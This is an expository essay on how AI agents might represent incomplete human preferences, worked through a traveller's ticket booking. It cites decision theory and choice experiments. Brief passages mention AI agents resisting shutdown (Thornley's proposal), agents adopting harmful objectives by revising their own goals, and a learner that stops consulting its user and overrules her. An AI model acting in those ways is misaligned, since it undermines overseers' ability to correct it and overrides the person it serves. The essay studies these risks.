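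An option is optimal if it is at least as good as every other option on the menu, and maximal if no other option is strictly preferred to it. Every optimal option is maximal, but a maximal option may not be optimal. On Mara's menu, the fast flight and the train are both maximal, and no ticket is optimal. A finite menu always has a maximal option unless strict preferences form a cycle, so gaps in the preferences alone don't prevent a choice.

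If preferences are transitive, the sets of optimal and maximal options differ only when no option is optimal. Suppose x is optimal and z is maximal. Then x is at least as good as z, but not strictly better because z is maximal, so z must be at least as good as x. Since x is at least as good as everything on the menu, transitivity implies that z is too, so z is also optimal. An agent that chooses a maximal option therefore chooses an optimal one whenever one exists.

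Sen gives two reasons why the act of choosing needs separate attention. One is that a person may have to choose before they have finished judging. In the old story, Buridan's ass starves between two haystacks because it can't decide which is better. Neither haystack is optimal, but both are maximal, and starving is worse than either. Mara's agent faces a milder version of this problem if the fares expire at midnight.

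The other reason is that people may care about how a choice is made, including who makes it. Mara might happily choose the train on a whim but mind if an agent did the same for her. The agent can learn from the maximal set which tickets her preferences don't rule out, but not whether she would want it to choose among them.

### Comparativism

The philosopher Ruth Chang, in *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability*, argues that choosing an option may not be justified even if no other option is better. Her view, *comparativism*, holds that a choice between two options can be justified only if they are comparable. The opposing view, *maximalism*, holds that an option is justified as long as it is not worse than any other.

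Chang holds that comparisons are always made in some respect. Cheese is better than chalk in taste, but it makes no sense to ask which is better without specifying a respect. The fast flight is better than the train in price but worse in emissions. According to comparativism, a choice between them can be justified only if they are comparable in whatever matters to the decision as a whole.

Comparativism doesn't require much else. The options need no common unit, such as pounds or points. One consideration may trump another instead of outweighing it, as Mara's promise trumps any saving. The comparison also doesn't have to be conscious. *Are Hard Choices Cases of Incomparability?* (Chang 2012) treats comparativism as a thesis about what makes a choice justified, not about how people should deliberate. A person who never compared the options could therefore have made a justified choice, and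 an agent with a poor representation could make one by luck.

Chang links how two options compare to the reasons for choosing one and to the kind of action that results. The examples in the last column apply this to Mara.

| How the options compare | Reasons | What the person does | Mara's trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| One is better | Most reason to take it | Chooses it | Fast flight over late flight |
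| Equally good | Sufficient reason to take either | Picks one | Two identical seats on the train |
| Incomparable | Neither most reason nor sufficient reason | Plumps for one | Perhaps the fast flight and the train |

Picking and plumping are both arbitrary, and an agent could use the same random number for either. But picking is supported by reasons that balance, while plumping is choosing when reasons can no longer guide the choice. If the flight and the train are incomparable, then on Chang's view no choice of one over the other is justified, even if the agent represents them accurately. An accurate representation would at least stop the agent from claiming that its choice was justified.

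The table has a "perhaps" because Chang uses "incomparable" more narrowly than this discussion has so far. She thinks two options can be comparable even when one is not better than, worse than or equal to the other, and she calls this fourth relation being *on a par*. If the flight and the train are on a par, comparativism allows a justified choice between them. Boot (2008) challenges her argument that parity is possible, and contrasts her with the philosopher Joseph Raz, who regards such options as incomparable and thinks that reason can't guide the choice between them.

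A preference relation doesn't distinguish options that are on a par from options that can't be compared at all, because in both cases neither is at least as good as the other. So if Chang is right, even a representation that encodes Mara's preference relation exactly can't show whether a choice between the flight and the train could be justified. To show that, it would also have to record parity.

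Maximalism is appealing because it seems fair to choose an option that no stronger reason has ruled out. Chang replies that incomparable options were never in competition, because nothing relates their merits to each other. She suspects that maximalists are thinking of narrower domains such as the law. The law doesn't regulate how often people brush their teeth, so brushing two or three times a day is legally justified by default. Practical reason covers every intentional action, so no action can be practically justified by default.

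This reply may help the maximalist when an agent acts on someone's behalf. The first premise is about whether a choice is justified *by Mara's preferences*, which are a narrower domain than practical reason as a whole. They rule out the late flight but don't decide between the other two tickets. Either of those could then be justified by default, on Chang's own account of the law.

The analogy isn't perfect, because the law doesn't address toothbrushing, while Mara has thought about both tickets without reaching a view. A comparativist can also compare the train with each alternative separately. The agent has good reason to book the train rather than the late flight, but no such reason to choose it over the fast flight. This seems the most useful answer for Mara to me, because she can see which part of the booking her preferences support.

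### Objections to the premises

An agent only needs to find a good option, so its representation may not have to get the rest of the ranking right. As the cancelled dinner showed, this holds only as long as the menus the agent might face are limited. If any two options might be the only ones left, the agent has to get every strict preference right, because the preferred option in each pair would then be the best one available. How much of the ranking matters therefore depends on which options can sell out, and that depends more on the airlines and railways than on Mara.

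Another objection is that the agent could ask Mara. It would then need only a coarse model and a way to recognise when that model isn't good enough. This is a good answer to the second premise, since Mara's reply provides information from outside the representation. But the agent still has to know when to ask, and a single score is a poor guide to that. Suppose it asks whenever the top two scores are within 15 points. With e at 60, it asks about the train and the fast flight, which are 10 points apart. But if the train sells out, it also asks whether Mara would rather pay £90 or £99 for the same flight, because those scores are 9 points apart.

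A range of weights works better here. If the agent stores only that e lies somewhere between 40 and 60, the fast flight scores between −130 and −150 and the train scores −140. Neither is ahead across the whole range, so the agent has reason to ask Mara. The £90 flight beats the £99 one at every value, so the agent doesn't need to ask about those. The range is still a crude model of Mara, but unlike a single weight, it lets the agent tell when to ask. If Mara answers, "Oh, just take the train", the agent is justified in choosing it even if she doesn't prefer it, because she was entitled to decide.

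Zhi-Xuan and colleagues raise the more radical objection that preferences are the wrong source of justification. They argue that an AI system should meet the norms appropriate to its role. They think much of the training that engineers describe as learning human preferences already works this way. The people who compare a language model's responses usually judge whether a response is helpful, truthful or harmless, not whether they would enjoy it themselves.

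A role norm can make a very simple representation of preferences sufficient to justify a choice. Suppose a booking service tells its customers that it buys the cheapest ticket that arrives on time, and it books Mara a flight. If she asks why, it can truthfully say that this was the cheapest ticket that would get her to the recital on time. It needs only a goal and a list of prices to give that answer, and it makes no claim that she prefers the flight to the train.

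Other norms require a more expressive model. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that a good general-purpose assistant recognises when a choice is hard, helps the person make an informed choice and stays agnostic about which option is best. A complete ranking isn't enough for this, because it can't mark a choice as hard. A good assistant also avoids extrapolating preferences from one context to another without good reason, so it has to track where each preference came from. Role norms therefore change which distinctions an agent needs, but they don't remove the need for them. The paper leaves the content of these norms for society to decide.

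The same authors give some reason to doubt the fourth premise. They think a single numerical reward can be adequate in narrow contexts, such as travel planning, where people are willing to trade their values against each other. That is probably true of most trips. Someone choosing between two flights can usually say how much an extra hour is worth, and an agent with a decent weight for time will serve her well. Mara's trip is harder because it involves a promise and a concern about emissions, and she hasn't decided how much either is worth to her.

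### Reasons that an ordering leaves out

So far we have asked whether a representation orders the options as the person does. Even a perfect ordering shows only that Mara prefers the fast flight to the late one. If she asked the agent why it thought so, it could only repeat that she does.

An agent can justify some choices just by citing the person's preference. In *The Logic of Preference* (1963), the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright distinguished *extrinsic* preferences, which rest on a reason, from *intrinsic* ones, which don't. Mara's preference for window seats may be intrinsic. If so, an agent that books one because she likes them has fully justified its choice. Her preference for arriving on time is extrinsic because it rests on her promise.

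The difference matters when the reason for a preference no longer holds. Suppose Mara's sister phones to say that someone else will perform the opening piece and Mara needn't hurry. The promise no longer binds Mara, and the late £40 flight may now be the best ticket. Both agents would still reject it, because neither has a record of why arriving late was bad. One stored only the ordering, and the other still applies its 1,000-point penalty for missing the opening.

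Dietrich and List give a formal account of how preferences depend on reasons. They treat a reason as a proposition that is true of some options and false of others. Let M be the set of reasons that currently motivate a person, and let $\succeq_M$ be her preference relation when they do. A person then has a whole family of preference relations, one for each set of reasons that could motivate her. Two axioms connect them:

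- If the same motivating reasons are true of two options, she is indifferent between them.
- If new reasons start to motivate her but none of them is true of either option, her preference between the two doesn't change. Caring about whether dinner comes with Bordeaux, for example, shouldn't affect how she ranks two dinners without wine.

Dietrich and List prove that the family satisfies both axioms exactly when a single *weighing relation* ≥ ranks combinations of reasons so that

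$$x \succeq_M y \iff \{R \in M : R \text{ is true of } x\} \geq \{R \in M : R \text{ is true of } y\}.$$

To compare two tickets, the agent lists the motivating reasons true of each and looks up which list ranks higher. Suppose Mara's motivating reasons, M, are that a ticket is on time, has low emissions, costs under £100 or costs under £50. The fast flight is on time and under £100, and the late flight is under £100 and under £50. Her weighing relation ranks the fast flight's combination higher. After her sister's call, being on time is no longer in M. The only remaining reason for the fast flight is that it costs under £100, while the late flight is both under £100 and under £50. Her preference therefore switches to the late flight, even though her weighing relation hasn't changed.

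In a special case, each reason has a fixed numerical weight, and the combination of reasons with the larger total ranks higher. In one of the paper's examples, someone gives a weight of 2 to health care that is available to everyone and 1 to health care that is cheap for her. If both reasons motivate her, she prefers a system that is universal but expensive for her to one that is cheap for her but not universal. If only cheapness motivates her, her preference reverses. Outside this special case, whether a reason counts for or against an option can depend on which other reasons are present, just as a hotel room was good for Mara only if she stayed for dinner.

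Storing reasons can also reveal inconsistencies that are not visible in the preference orderings. Dietrich and List imagine a market with three cars, each of which has exactly two of the features fast, big and environmentally friendly. A buyer can have a transitive ranking of the cars for every set of motivating reasons even though the weighing relation behind those rankings is cyclic, with fast above big, big above environmentally friendly, and environmentally friendly above fast. No car has just one feature, so no set of reasons brings all three comparisons together. If the market also offered cars with every other possible combination of the features, a transitive ranking of the larger menu would rule out the cycle. An agent that infers a buyer's reasons from her preferences among three cars may therefore have little basis for advising her about a fourth.

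The theory doesn't address Mara's original gap. Dietrich and List assume that each preference relation in the family is complete, so even with all her reasons considered, she would still have to rank the fast flight against the train or be indifferent between them. Including reasons and allowing incomparability are separate kinds of expressivity. A representation can have either without the other, and an agent may need both.

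### Evaluate, commensurate, decide

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose a model of human decisions that allows for both, called Evaluate, Commensurate, then Decide. In the first stage, a separate procedure for each value rates or ranks the options. The second stage weighs these results against each other where the person is willing to do so. It produces an ordering specific to the context, which may leave some options unranked and may include justifications for the trade-offs. The third stage turns this ordering into an action.

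For Mara, the first stage would rank the tickets separately for keeping her promise, price, time and emissions. In the second, the promise would take priority over everything else, but how to weigh emissions against price and time would remain undecided. In the third, she would take one of the two remaining tickets or think a little longer. A record of these stages would show that the flight and the train are unranked because she has no settled view on how much emissions matter here, so an agent would know to ask her about that.

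Evaluating an option can require more than observing its features. For example, to judge whether an action was helpful, someone has to estimate what the other person was trying to do and whether the action helped them get closer to doing it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore resist treating values as ordinary features with weights, and they suggest that language models could supply some of the understanding these judgments require.

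They offer the model as a description of how people decide, not as a design for an AI system. The description has exceptions, since people often act from habit without going through the stages. An agent's designer could borrow the model's structure, but only Mara can confirm that she weighs things as the designer supposes.

### Thick models of value

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) further argues that a preference ordering can't easily represent the reasons behind what someone values, such as valuing honesty because it enables trust, or looking after her health in order to be there for her children. An ordering also mixes values with everything else that affects choice. If someone puts her career ahead of her relationships, the ordering is the same whether she is ambitious or giving in to social pressure, so an agent that uses it may act on the pressure rather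 than on her values.

Written instructions can include the reasons, but the paper argues that text alone is too loose. Suppose a student asks a system told to "be helpful" for the answers to a take-home exam. The system could conclude that helping means giving the answers, refusing so that the student learns, or explaining the ideas without solving the problems. The instruction doesn't relate helpfulness to learning or integrity, so the system has to work out how they relate each time, and may do so inconsistently.

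Edelman and colleagues propose an alternative, *thick models of value*, which constrain what can count as a value or a norm and how values relate to each other. They compare this to a grammar, which constrains the form of sentences without dictating what people say. A model might include only considerations that are part of living well, and exclude merely instrumental ones such as acquiring wealth. It might require that a community actually practise a norm, or that a person see a change in their values as an improvement. One existing method is to interview people about what they attend to when they make a meaningful choice, and record answers such as kindness or compassion instead of slogans.

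If thick models worked, an agent could apply a reason to a case the person had never considered, and she could check whether she endorsed it. But the paper itself describes them as still mostly theoretical, with few implementations. They are also designed to separate values from tastes and fads, which is more useful to an institution deciding what to promote than to an agent buying a ticket. Mara's liking for window seats is only a taste, but she would still want the agent to act on it.

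A stored reason must also affect the choice to justify it. If an agent notes that Mara promised her sister she would come, but then books the highest-scoring ticket without consulting the note, the promise played no part in the booking. Citing the promise afterwards would be no more honest than citing emissions to hide a commission.

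## Options that people cannot rank

When Mara says she prefers neither the fast flight nor the train, she could mean several things. She might think the tickets equally good, in which case the agent can book either. She might lack a fact, such as how often the flight runs late, which the agent should look up. Or she might know all she needs to know and still have no ranking. To respond well, the agent has to distinguish these cases and store her answer in a form that preserves the distinction.

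### The small-improvement test

The £1 cut to the train fare in the first section is an example of what Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, calls the small improvement test. Mara prefers the £139 train to the £140 train. If she were indifferent between the £140 train and the flight, she would also prefer the £139 train to the flight, by transitivity. But she still can't rank the £139 train against the flight, so she isn't indifferent between the flight and the £140 train.

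This test doesn't rule out missing information, because someone who doesn't know how often the flight runs late might also be unmoved by a pound. The next step is to supply the facts and see whether the gap remains. Wang uses an example from the philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre, whose student had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his mother. The choice would still be hard even if the student could predict exactly how much he would contribute to the war and how much his mother would suffer. Mara, who has the facts about both tickets, is in a similar position on a much smaller scale.

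A minority of philosophers, whom Wang mentions but doesn't try to refute, hold that of any two options, either one is better or they are equal, and that people in hard cases just can't tell which. Mara's answers would be the same whether or not these philosophers are right. The question matters less for the agent than for philosophy, because the agent has no ranking from her to act on in either case.

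She might also be bad at noticing small differences. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) describes a person who has a single utility function but can rank two options only if their utilities differ by more than some threshold. One small improvement may not settle a comparison for her, but two in a row always do, as the next proof shows.

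### Why one number per option is not enough

As the first section showed, no utility function u can represent Mara's preferences if equal scores mean indifference. The small improvement shows that this is still true if equal scores mean only that she prefers neither option. F stands for the flight, and T₁₄₀ and T₁₃₉ stand for the train at each fare. Mara prefers neither train to the flight, nor the flight to either train, so u(T₁₄₀) = u(F) = u(T₁₃₉). The two trains then have equal scores, although she prefers the cheaper one.

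The designer might instead add a margin, so that Mara prefers one option to another only if its score is higher by more than σ. Suppose she still can't rank the train against the flight when the fare falls to £138. She prefers each cheaper train to the next, and she doesn't prefer the flight to the £140 train, so

$$u(T_{138}) > u(T_{139}) + \sigma > u(T_{140}) + 2\sigma \geq u(F) + \sigma.$$

The £138 train therefore scores higher than the flight by more than the margin, which would mean that she prefers it. She doesn't, so a score with a margin doesn't represent her preferences either. The same inequality distinguishes Mara from someone who merely has trouble noticing small differences.

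### Several utility functions that must agree

A set of utility functions can represent the gap. The agent earlier used a range of 40 to 60 for e to decide when to ask Mara. If she considers all the values in that range reasonable, and no others, each one gives a utility function. The agent treats one ticket as at least as good as another only if it scores at least as high under every function. Because the scores change linearly with e, the agent only has to check 40 and 60.

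| Ticket | Score if e = 40 | Score if e = 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Fast flight at £90 | −130 | −150 |
| Same flight at £99 | −139 | −159 |
| Slow train at £140 | −140 | −140 |
| Slow train at £139 | −139 | −139 |
| Late flight at £40 | −1,080 | −1,100 |

All the functions rank the late flight last. Some rank the £90 flight above the £140 train and others rank it below, so the two are incomparable. Taking a pound off the train fare doesn't change that. The train ranks above the £90 flight only if it costs £130 or less, and below it only if it costs £150 or more.

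The economist Robert Aumann studied utility theory without completeness in 1962, and Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok gave the theory its general form in 2004. Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, summarise the rule for gambles p and q and a set U of utility functions:

$$p \succeq q \iff E[u(p)] \geq E[u(q)] \text{ for every } u \in U.$$

If U contains only one function, this is ordinary expected utility. Two gambles from their experiment show how a larger set can leave options unranked. One pays $14 if a certain word is not a verb and $2 if it is, and the other pays $9 if the word is not a verb and $11 if it is. Suppose the chance of a verb is one third. A person who cares only about the average payoff values the gambles at $10 and about $9.67, so she takes the first. A person with a logarithmic utility function, for whom each extra dollar matters less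 than the last, values them about as much as sure payments of $7.32 and $9.62, so she takes the second. Someone who finds both attitudes to risk reasonable can't rank the two gambles.

Gaps in a person's ranking can also come from her beliefs. The economist Truman Bewley's model uses one utility function and a set of probabilities, and it ranks one option above another only if, again, all of them agree. For the person who cares only about averages, the first gamble is better if the chance of a verb is below 5/14, or about 36%, and worse if it is above. If she can say only that the chance is between 30% and 50%, she can't rank the gambles. Better information could close this gap, but it wouldn't help her choose an attitude to risk.

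A simpler device gives each option an interval of utilities and ranks one option above another only if its whole interval is higher. With the £90 flight at −150 to −130 and the train at −140, the two stay unranked, as Mara leaves them. But the £99 flight has an interval from −159 to −139, which overlaps with that of the £90 flight, so the agent loses Mara's preference for paying less for the same seat. Choosing other intervals doesn't solve the problem. Any intervals that rank the £90 flight above the same flight at £91, and the £139 train above the £140 train, also rank one of these flights against one of these trains, which Mara does not do. If the interval of the £90 flight starts at least as high as that of the £139 train, it lies entirely above the interval of the £140 train. If it starts lower, the interval of the £139 train lies entirely above that of the £91 flight.

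### Experiments that let people decline to rank

Most experiments on choice make people pick something, which hides cases where they can't rank the options. Nielsen and Rigotti let participants say that they couldn't rank two options. They asked 639 people online to compare gambles whose payoffs depended on whether a dictionary's word of the day, three days later, would be a verb. For each of 50 pairs, participants could rank either gamble higher, rank both the same, or say they didn't know how they ranked them. Participants had a reason not to guess, because an algorithm used their rankings to estimate their preferences and could then choose a gamble for them from a pair they had never seen.

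About 39% of participants answered "don't know" at least once, but they did so in only about 3% of comparisons. Participants distinguished "don't know" from "equal". When both gambles were identical, 93% ranked them the same and fewer than 1% said they didn't know. "Don't know" answers tended to concern gambles with very different payoffs, while participants more often called gambles equal when the payoffs were close. Vague beliefs about probabilities explain little of this, because 37% of new participants still answered "don't know" at least once when Nielsen and Rigotti told them the exact probability of each outcome.

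The original participants also answered the same questions without the options "same" and "don't know". In 14% of the cases where they had stated a strict preference, they now chose the other gamble. If every such reversal is a sign of incomparability, 98% of participants had incomplete preferences, counting those who said so directly.

That 98% is weak evidence. Each person stated about 45 strict preferences, so if everyone made random slips 14% of the time, only about one person in a thousand would show no reversals. Slips at roughly that rate are plausible, since even when one gamble paid more whatever happened, participants failed to state a preference for it in 11% of cases. The questions with the most reversals also drew the most "don't know" answers from other people, with correlations of at least 0.8. This is better evidence, but it isn't conclusive, because people might also reverse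 themselves more often when two options are nearly equal.

In *Revealed Preferences Under Uncertainty*, Cettolin and Riedl (2019) looked for choices that no complete ranking could explain. Participants could let chance decide between a lottery with known odds and a bet on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn with an unknown mix of colours. Someone might do this to hedge, so the experiment also measured how much participants would pay for the option. Hedging does not easily explain why someone would let chance decide but refuse to pay anything to do so. About half of the participants behaved as a version of Bewley's model predicts.

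In *Difficult Decisions*, Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025) had 218 students bet on which of two shapes was larger. For each shape, the students stated the odds at which they would swap the bet for a lottery, either as a single figure or as a range. They could also choose one of the two bets or mix them. Students gave at least one range in 41% of rounds, and in 43% of those rounds their answers were inconsistent with every complete ranking in a broad class that allows for hedging. 73% of students gave such answers at least once.

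The experiment included two squares and two rectangles with almost the same areas as the squares. Students were about equally good at finding the larger square (58%) and the larger rectangle (55%). But they gave even odds for both bets, a sign of indifference, in 50% of the rounds with squares and only 18% of those with rectangles. They gave a range in 32% of the rounds with squares and 54% of those with rectangles. People can compare squares by judging one length but have to combine two to compare rectangles, so the number of attributes seems to affect whether they feel indifferent or unable to rank.

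These two experiments are about imprecise beliefs. Every student wanted to bet on the larger shape and could have identified it with a ruler. Mara has nothing left to measure, so experiments on tastes are closer to her case.

*Choice, Deferral and Consistency* (Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues, 2014) studied choices among five headsets with similar prices but different features. Of 282 people, 128 had to choose from every menu, while the other 154 could defer, at a cost of £1 or 50p if they later won a headset. About 35% of those who could defer did so at least once. In one version, they could try the headsets before choosing again, which might have been a reason to wait, but people deferred about as often in the other version, where waiting gave them no new information.

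The option to defer also seemed to make people's remaining choices more consistent. Among those who had it, 71% made no circular choices, compared with 57% of those who had to choose. Part of this gap arises because people who defer make fewer choices and so have fewer chances to contradict themselves. Correcting for this reduces the gap from 14 percentage points to about 6. The gap was concentrated among people who scored as indecisive on a questionnaire. Of these, 46% made no circular choices when they had to choose, and 76% made none when they could defer. For decisive people, the figures were 69% and 71%.

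A different experiment, in *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences* (Gerasimou, 2021), suggests that much apparent hesitation is ordinary indifference. In it, 138 people chose from 50 menus of gift cards and could pick several items from each. For 72% of them, a utility function fits the choices from at least 35 of the 50 menus. Of this group, 83% had at least one tie between different items, and the average was more than three. However, a utility function fits every choice for only 4% of all participants, and nobody could defer or say that two items were incomparable. Someone who couldn't rank two gift cards may have ticked both, which the analysis would treat as a tie, so the experiment is good evidence that ties are common but not that incomparability is rare.

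For simple choices about money, a model that ranks every pair of options probably gets most comparisons right, and Nielsen and Rigotti think that forced choices approximate people's tastes fairly well there. They found many more gaps in people's preferences when they hid some of the payoffs and wrote others as long sums, and about half of participants said they didn't know. Some of those gaps came from missing information, so it is hard to say how often a traveller like Mara would be unable to rank her options even if she had all the facts.

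### How forced answers mislead a learner

The comparisons that engineers use to train reward models usually allow only two answers. Benavoli and colleagues show how this can make a rational person look error-prone. They model someone with two utility functions, ν₁ and ν₂, which sometimes disagree. When a question forces her to choose, she combines them as wν₁ + (1 − w)ν₂. Nothing in her preferences determines the weight w, so it varies from one occasion to the next around an average t. If it doesn't vary much, the probability that she picks x over y is approximately

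$$P(x \succ y) \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{\nu'(x) - \nu'(y)}{\tau\,\big|\nu_1(x)-\nu_1(y) - (\nu_2(x)-\nu_2(y))\big|}\right), \qquad \nu' = t\nu_1 + (1-t)\nu_2,$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and τ is the standard deviation of w. A person with the single utility function ν′ who made random errors would have choice probabilities of the same form. The one difference is that here the apparent errors depend on the options and are larger when the two utility functions pull in opposite directions.

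Suppose that whenever Mara has to choose, she settles on a value of e, and that these values have a mean of 51 and a standard deviation of 4. She picks the train if e is above 50, which happens about 60% of the time and matches the six train answers out of ten in the first section. Between the £90 and £99 offers for the same flight, she always picks the cheaper one, because e makes no difference. A learner that assumes a single utility function will infer that the train is slightly better for her and that her four flight answers were mistakes.

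This affects whether the agent will ask her again. Benavoli and colleagues study a game in which a robot can take a new action, keep the status quo, or defer to a person. If the robot is certain that the new action is worth 10 to the person and the status quo 8, but expects her to pick the wrong one a fifth of the time, then acting is worth 10 and deferring is worth only 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 8 = 9.6. A robot that is certain about her utilities and thinks she makes errors never gains by deferring. In 1,000 simulated games, a learner that kept only its best estimate of the person's utilities never deferred.

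An agent that learned from Mara's forced answers could therefore stop consulting her about whether to take the flight or the train because her answers varied. They varied because she could not rank the two, so the agent would be overruling her on a question she had not settled.

Benavoli and colleagues propose letting people say that options are incomparable and having the robot learn several utility functions. They prove that for a rational person, deferring is never dominated, which means that no other action beats it under the rule that compares all the functions. This makes deferring permissible but doesn't guarantee that the robot will do it. If the person makes errors and the robot is certain about her utilities, deferring is still always dominated. The robot therefore needs to represent its own uncertainty as well as the gaps in her preferences.

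### Wang's argument about optimisers

Wang argues that the difficulty extends beyond training data, and that AI agents that optimise can't identify *hard choices*, defined as choices between incomparable options. An agent that combines its objectives into a single score assumes completeness from the start. Self-driving cars, for example, typically choose the path with the best weighted sum of scores for safety, comfort, progress and other aims. Engineers tune the weights until the car drives reliably, and nobody claims that the weights are morally correct.

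The main alternative is *Pareto optimisation*, which discards an option only if another is better in some respect and worse in none. The remaining options form the *Pareto front*. Pareto optimisation doesn't rank the options on the front, so it seems to allow for incomparability, but some of them may be clearly better than others. All three tickets on Mara's menu are on the front. The late flight is there because it is the cheapest, and the front doesn't show that Mara rules it out.

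The front also doesn't distinguish incomparability from indifference. In Wang's example, a consumer compares three apples and four oranges with one apple and seven oranges. Both bundles are on the front whether she finds them equally good or can't rank them. Measures of how undecided a model is have a similar problem. A language model might give two options equal probability because they are equally good, because it lacks information or because they are incomparable.

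Wang suggests remedying this with an ensemble of scoring models that weigh the objectives slightly differently. The idea builds on a proposal by the philosophers Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz that options are incomparable when it is permissible to prefer either one. They compare a person's permissible rankings to the members of a jury. If all the models rank one option first, the agent prefers it. If they all score two options as equal, the agent is indifferent, and if they disagree, the choice is hard. For Mara, one model could use e = 40 and another e = 60.

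This design again uses a set of utility functions, with a rule that requires unanimity. Each model in the ensemble still maximises a score, so Wang's argument counts against the two standard designs but not against every system built from optimisers. Wang explores the idea only conceptually and doesn't test it in practice.

Engineers already use ensembles to represent uncertainty, assuming that some set of weights is correct and that more data will help find it. Under incomparability, no single set is correct. The numbers 40 and 60 look the same in both cases, so an agent also needs to record why it has a range. More questions should narrow the range if the agent is merely uncertain about Mara's weight, but if she has said that no exact figure is right, they would only press her to invent one.

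Wang also doubts that surveys could supply the necessary data, because few people have a clear concept of incomparability. Participants in Nielsen and Rigotti's experiment distinguished "don't know" from "the same" fairly well, which gives some reason for optimism. But people may also answer "don't know" because they lack information, so a survey would need follow-up questions to identify incomparability.

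Even an agent that identified hard choices would face what Wang calls the Resolution Problem. *Resolving* a hard choice means coming to prefer one option by deliberating, without learning new facts. People do this by reconsidering their aims, as Sartre's student might by deciding what kind of son or citizen he wanted to be. Wang thinks that no known technology lets AI agents revise their objectives in a comparable way, since even systems that modify their own rewards do so under rules that people designed. It is also unclear whether agents should have this ability, because an agent that could change its objectives might adopt harmful ones, and its decisions would be harder to interpret.

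When an agent has one user, the problem is smaller than it seems, because the preference that needs to form is Mara's and she can deliberate for herself. The agent can help by showing her the price and emissions of each trip. Changing its own weights until the train ranked first would not resolve the choice for her.

### Selecting from an incomplete ranking

An agent can act on an incomplete ranking by picking a maximal option, one that no other option beats. Benavoli and colleagues describe two ways to decide which options remain when there are several utility functions. The first keeps every option that no single rival beats under all the functions. The second keeps only options that come first under at least one function.

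These rules can give different results. Suppose Mara could also travel partly by train and partly by air for £118, arriving on time with half the fast flight's emissions. This combined ticket scores −138 if e is 40, and −148 if e is 60. It beats the train at 40 and the fast flight at 60, so neither rival beats it throughout the range, and the first rule keeps it. The second rule drops it because it never comes first at any value of e in the range. Even at 50, where the other two tickets score −140, it scores −143. The second rule seems better if Mara thinks each value of e is a reasonable basis for deciding, since the combined ticket isn't the best choice at any of them. An agent that stores only her pairwise preferences can't apply that rule, because it has no record of which scores belong to the same value of e.

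Once the agent has discarded the rest, it can defer to Mara or choose at random. Wang points out that neither is always suitable. A coin toss seems fine for choosing between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona, but not for Sartre's student. A self-driving car can't hand control to its passenger at every hard choice, because the decisions come too fast. Deferring makes sense if Mara is available before the fares expire, and a random choice is reasonable if she isn't. If the agent does choose at random, it should record that it did so between tickets she hadn't ranked, so that it doesn't later mistake the booking for evidence of a preference.

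### Whether picking brings back a hidden weighting

Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, objects that keeping a set of undominated options only postpones the problem, because the agent must eventually act on one of them. To do so, it must weight the options implicitly, which ranks them after all, choose arbitrarily, which gives up the claim to follow the person's values, or ask a human each time, which is impractical at scale.

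Any single booking is compatible with some weighting. If the agent books the £140 train, it acts as it would with e at 55. But a weighting need not have produced the choice. Suppose the agent tosses a coin whenever the flight and the train are incomparable. It will choose the train half the time at a fare of £149 and half the time at £131. With a fixed e, it would always choose the train below some fare and the flight above it, so no fixed e can reproduce this pattern.

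Some ways of breaking ties contain a hidden weighting. If the website lists tickets from lowest to highest price and the agent takes the first one that remains, it will book the flight every time, as if e were below 50. Designers can test for this by changing the order of the list. The range from 40 to 60 is also a judgment about Mara's values that the agent could get wrong, but it is a weaker claim than any exact figure, and she can check it more easily.

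An arbitrary choice also doesn't abandon her preferences, since they favour neither ticket. The burden of deferring to her instead depends on how often people have gaps in their preferences. If they had them in only 3% of comparisons, as with Nielsen and Rigotti's simple gambles, an agent could reasonably ask about most of them. If gaps arose in half of all comparisons, Spizzirri's worry about scale would be serious.

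### Money pumps and pressure to complete preferences

Another objection is that an agent with incomplete preferences can lose money through a series of trades that each look acceptable. Philosophers call this a *money pump*. Suppose the agent has reserved the £139 train for Mara. It switches to the £90 flight and then back to the train, which now costs £140. Both switches are permissible because she ranks neither option above the other at those prices. Mara ends up paying £1 more for the train she started with.

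The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed giving AI agents incomplete preferences so that they don't resist shutdown. He replies that such an agent may lose money but doesn't have to. It can refuse any option that is worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up the £139 train, it may keep the flight but not switch to the £140 train. This rule never makes the agent act against a preference. But the agent must remember what it has turned down, because that limits what it may choose now.

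An agent with gaps in its preferences may also have a reason to close them. John Wentworth and David Lorell made an argument of this kind in 2023, which two of Mara's trips can illustrate. On both trips, the flight costs £90 and has high emissions. The train costs £132 on the first trip and £148 on the second, which is £42 and £58 more than the flight. Both differences lie between £40 and £60, so the tickets are incomparable on each trip. If the agent picks the flight first and the train second, Mara pays £238. If it picks the train first and the flight second, she pays £222 for the same total emissions.

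Each combination that avoids this waste matches a single value of e. Two flights match a value below 42, the train followed by the flight matches a value between 42 and 58, and two trains match a value above 58. With more trips, the agent still avoids waste only if it takes the train whenever the extra cost is below some cut-off, which works just like e. An agent that plans many similar choices efficiently will therefore behave as if it had complete preferences over them.

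This is a good reason to plan related bookings together, but it doesn't show that Mara has an exact weight for emissions. Her preferences allow any cut-off between 40 and 60, and none is more efficient than another. If the agent adopts 50 to avoid waste, it should store that number as its own working rule and keep the range as its record of what she thinks. It can then tell her truthfully that it used a cut-off to save her money across several trips, and change the figure if she would rather take the train more often.

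## How strongly people prefer, and what they will not trade

The agent could save Mara £16 across her two trips because it knew that the train cost £42 more than the flight on one trip and £58 more on the other. Most differences she cares about have no such number. If the agent knows only which ticket she prefers on each trip, and can't give her that ticket every time, it can't tell which preference matters more to her.

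Risk raises the same problem within a single choice, since a ranking of outcomes doesn't settle which gamble is better. If Mara prefers dinner to a sandwich and a sandwich to going hungry, the agent still can't tell whether to order a sandwich or gamble on a 70% chance of dinner and a 30% chance of nothing. It also needs to know how strongly she prefers dinner to a sandwich, compared with how strongly she prefers a sandwich to going hungry.

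### Two agents with the same record

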